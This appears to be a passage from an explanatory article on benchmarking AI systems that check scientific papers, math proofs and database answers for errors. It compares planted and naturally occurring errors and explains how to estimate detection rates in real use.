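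All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. A small random sample could easily miss such a concentrated weakness. The weakness doesn't show that the models failed because they are similar, since missing text may be hard for any reader to notice. Litvak did not measure false alarms or check all 100 errors by hand.

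Detection rates depend heavily on which errors are planted and how detection is scored. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. An error counted as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses, so some systems got no credit for errors they noted while working but left out of the final review.

### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid artificial errors by collecting real ones that someone has already confirmed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors in 83 papers published since 2024. SPOT includes an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it, for example in a correction or a retraction, which is strong evidence that the error is real. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported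 matched one on the list. The second figure may be too low, because any real error missing from the list counts as a false alarm.

Newer systems score much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used the 29 errors in SPOT that involve equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and examines each one at length, found 26 (89.7%). These scores are not directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, because this test used only a subset of SPOT's errors and gave credit for any logically equivalent description. The test also does not show how many false alarms the systems raised.

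SPOT also has a selection bias, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed. It lacks errors that both people and models tend to overlook.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses errors that experts found in models' solutions. Three leading models wrote 200 solutions to recent math competition problems, and the experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They marked 780 steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. The 1,080 correct steps serve the same purpose as twins, although they are not matched to the wrong ones.

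A verifier that accepted every step would be right 58% of the time, so Pandit and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and GPT-4.1 56.2%. Combined with another average in the paper, GPT-4.1's score implies that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. Many of the weaker verifiers among the 29 tested had the same problem.

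The study also shows why a model's performance in checking its own work should be compared with other models' performance in checking that same work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to find.

A 2026 test, *AdvancedMathBench*, includes proofs in more advanced mathematics. The strongest models mostly scored between 60 and 65 as verifiers, and several accepted too many flawed proofs. Some correctly rejected a proof but gave the wrong reason, which a score based only on verdicts would not reveal.

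### From chosen cases to ordinary use

A failure rate on chosen cases doesn't show how often a verifier fails in ordinary use, because the mix of cases is different and planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and uses a confidence score to decide whether to show each answer. They planted failures in correct answers to see whether each of the score's checks caught the failure it was built for. They also tested the score on the system's own answers to 1,534 questions. The score separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly in that test (0.62, where guessing scores 0.5) and withheld 35.7% of the correct answers.

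A check that catches the failure it was built for may still miss other mistakes. According to Venkat and Anjali, the failure that matters is a valid query that answers a question the user didn't ask. They add that a checker can't recover the intended meaning of a business term if the evidence doesn't define it.

Models may also be poor at imagining realistic mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that models asked to insert errors into papers sometimes produced superficial or stylistic ones, so its creators told them to plant errors that undermined each paper's main claims.

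Published cases become less useful as models learn them or developers tune verifiers on them. Litvak released all his materials and acknowledges that doing so "kills its utility", but he argues that others can repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Ebadian and colleagues published only part of their set. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that no website lists newly planted errors. However, a system that finds the original paper online could compare the two versions.

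Unlike chosen cases, a random sample can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and it shows how common each kind is. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of planted wrong numbers and 40% of planted misattributions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 65%. If experts check a random sample of ordinary claims and find that 80% of the false ones are misattributions and the rest are wrong numbers, a better estimate of the catch rate in ordinary use is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%.

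This estimate assumes that the verifier catches natural and planted errors of the same kind equally often. The team can test this by running the verifier on the false claims in the random sample. The sample will probably contain too few to measure the catch rate for each kind of error precisely, but if the verifier misses most of the natural wrong numbers, the 90% figure clearly doesn't apply to them.
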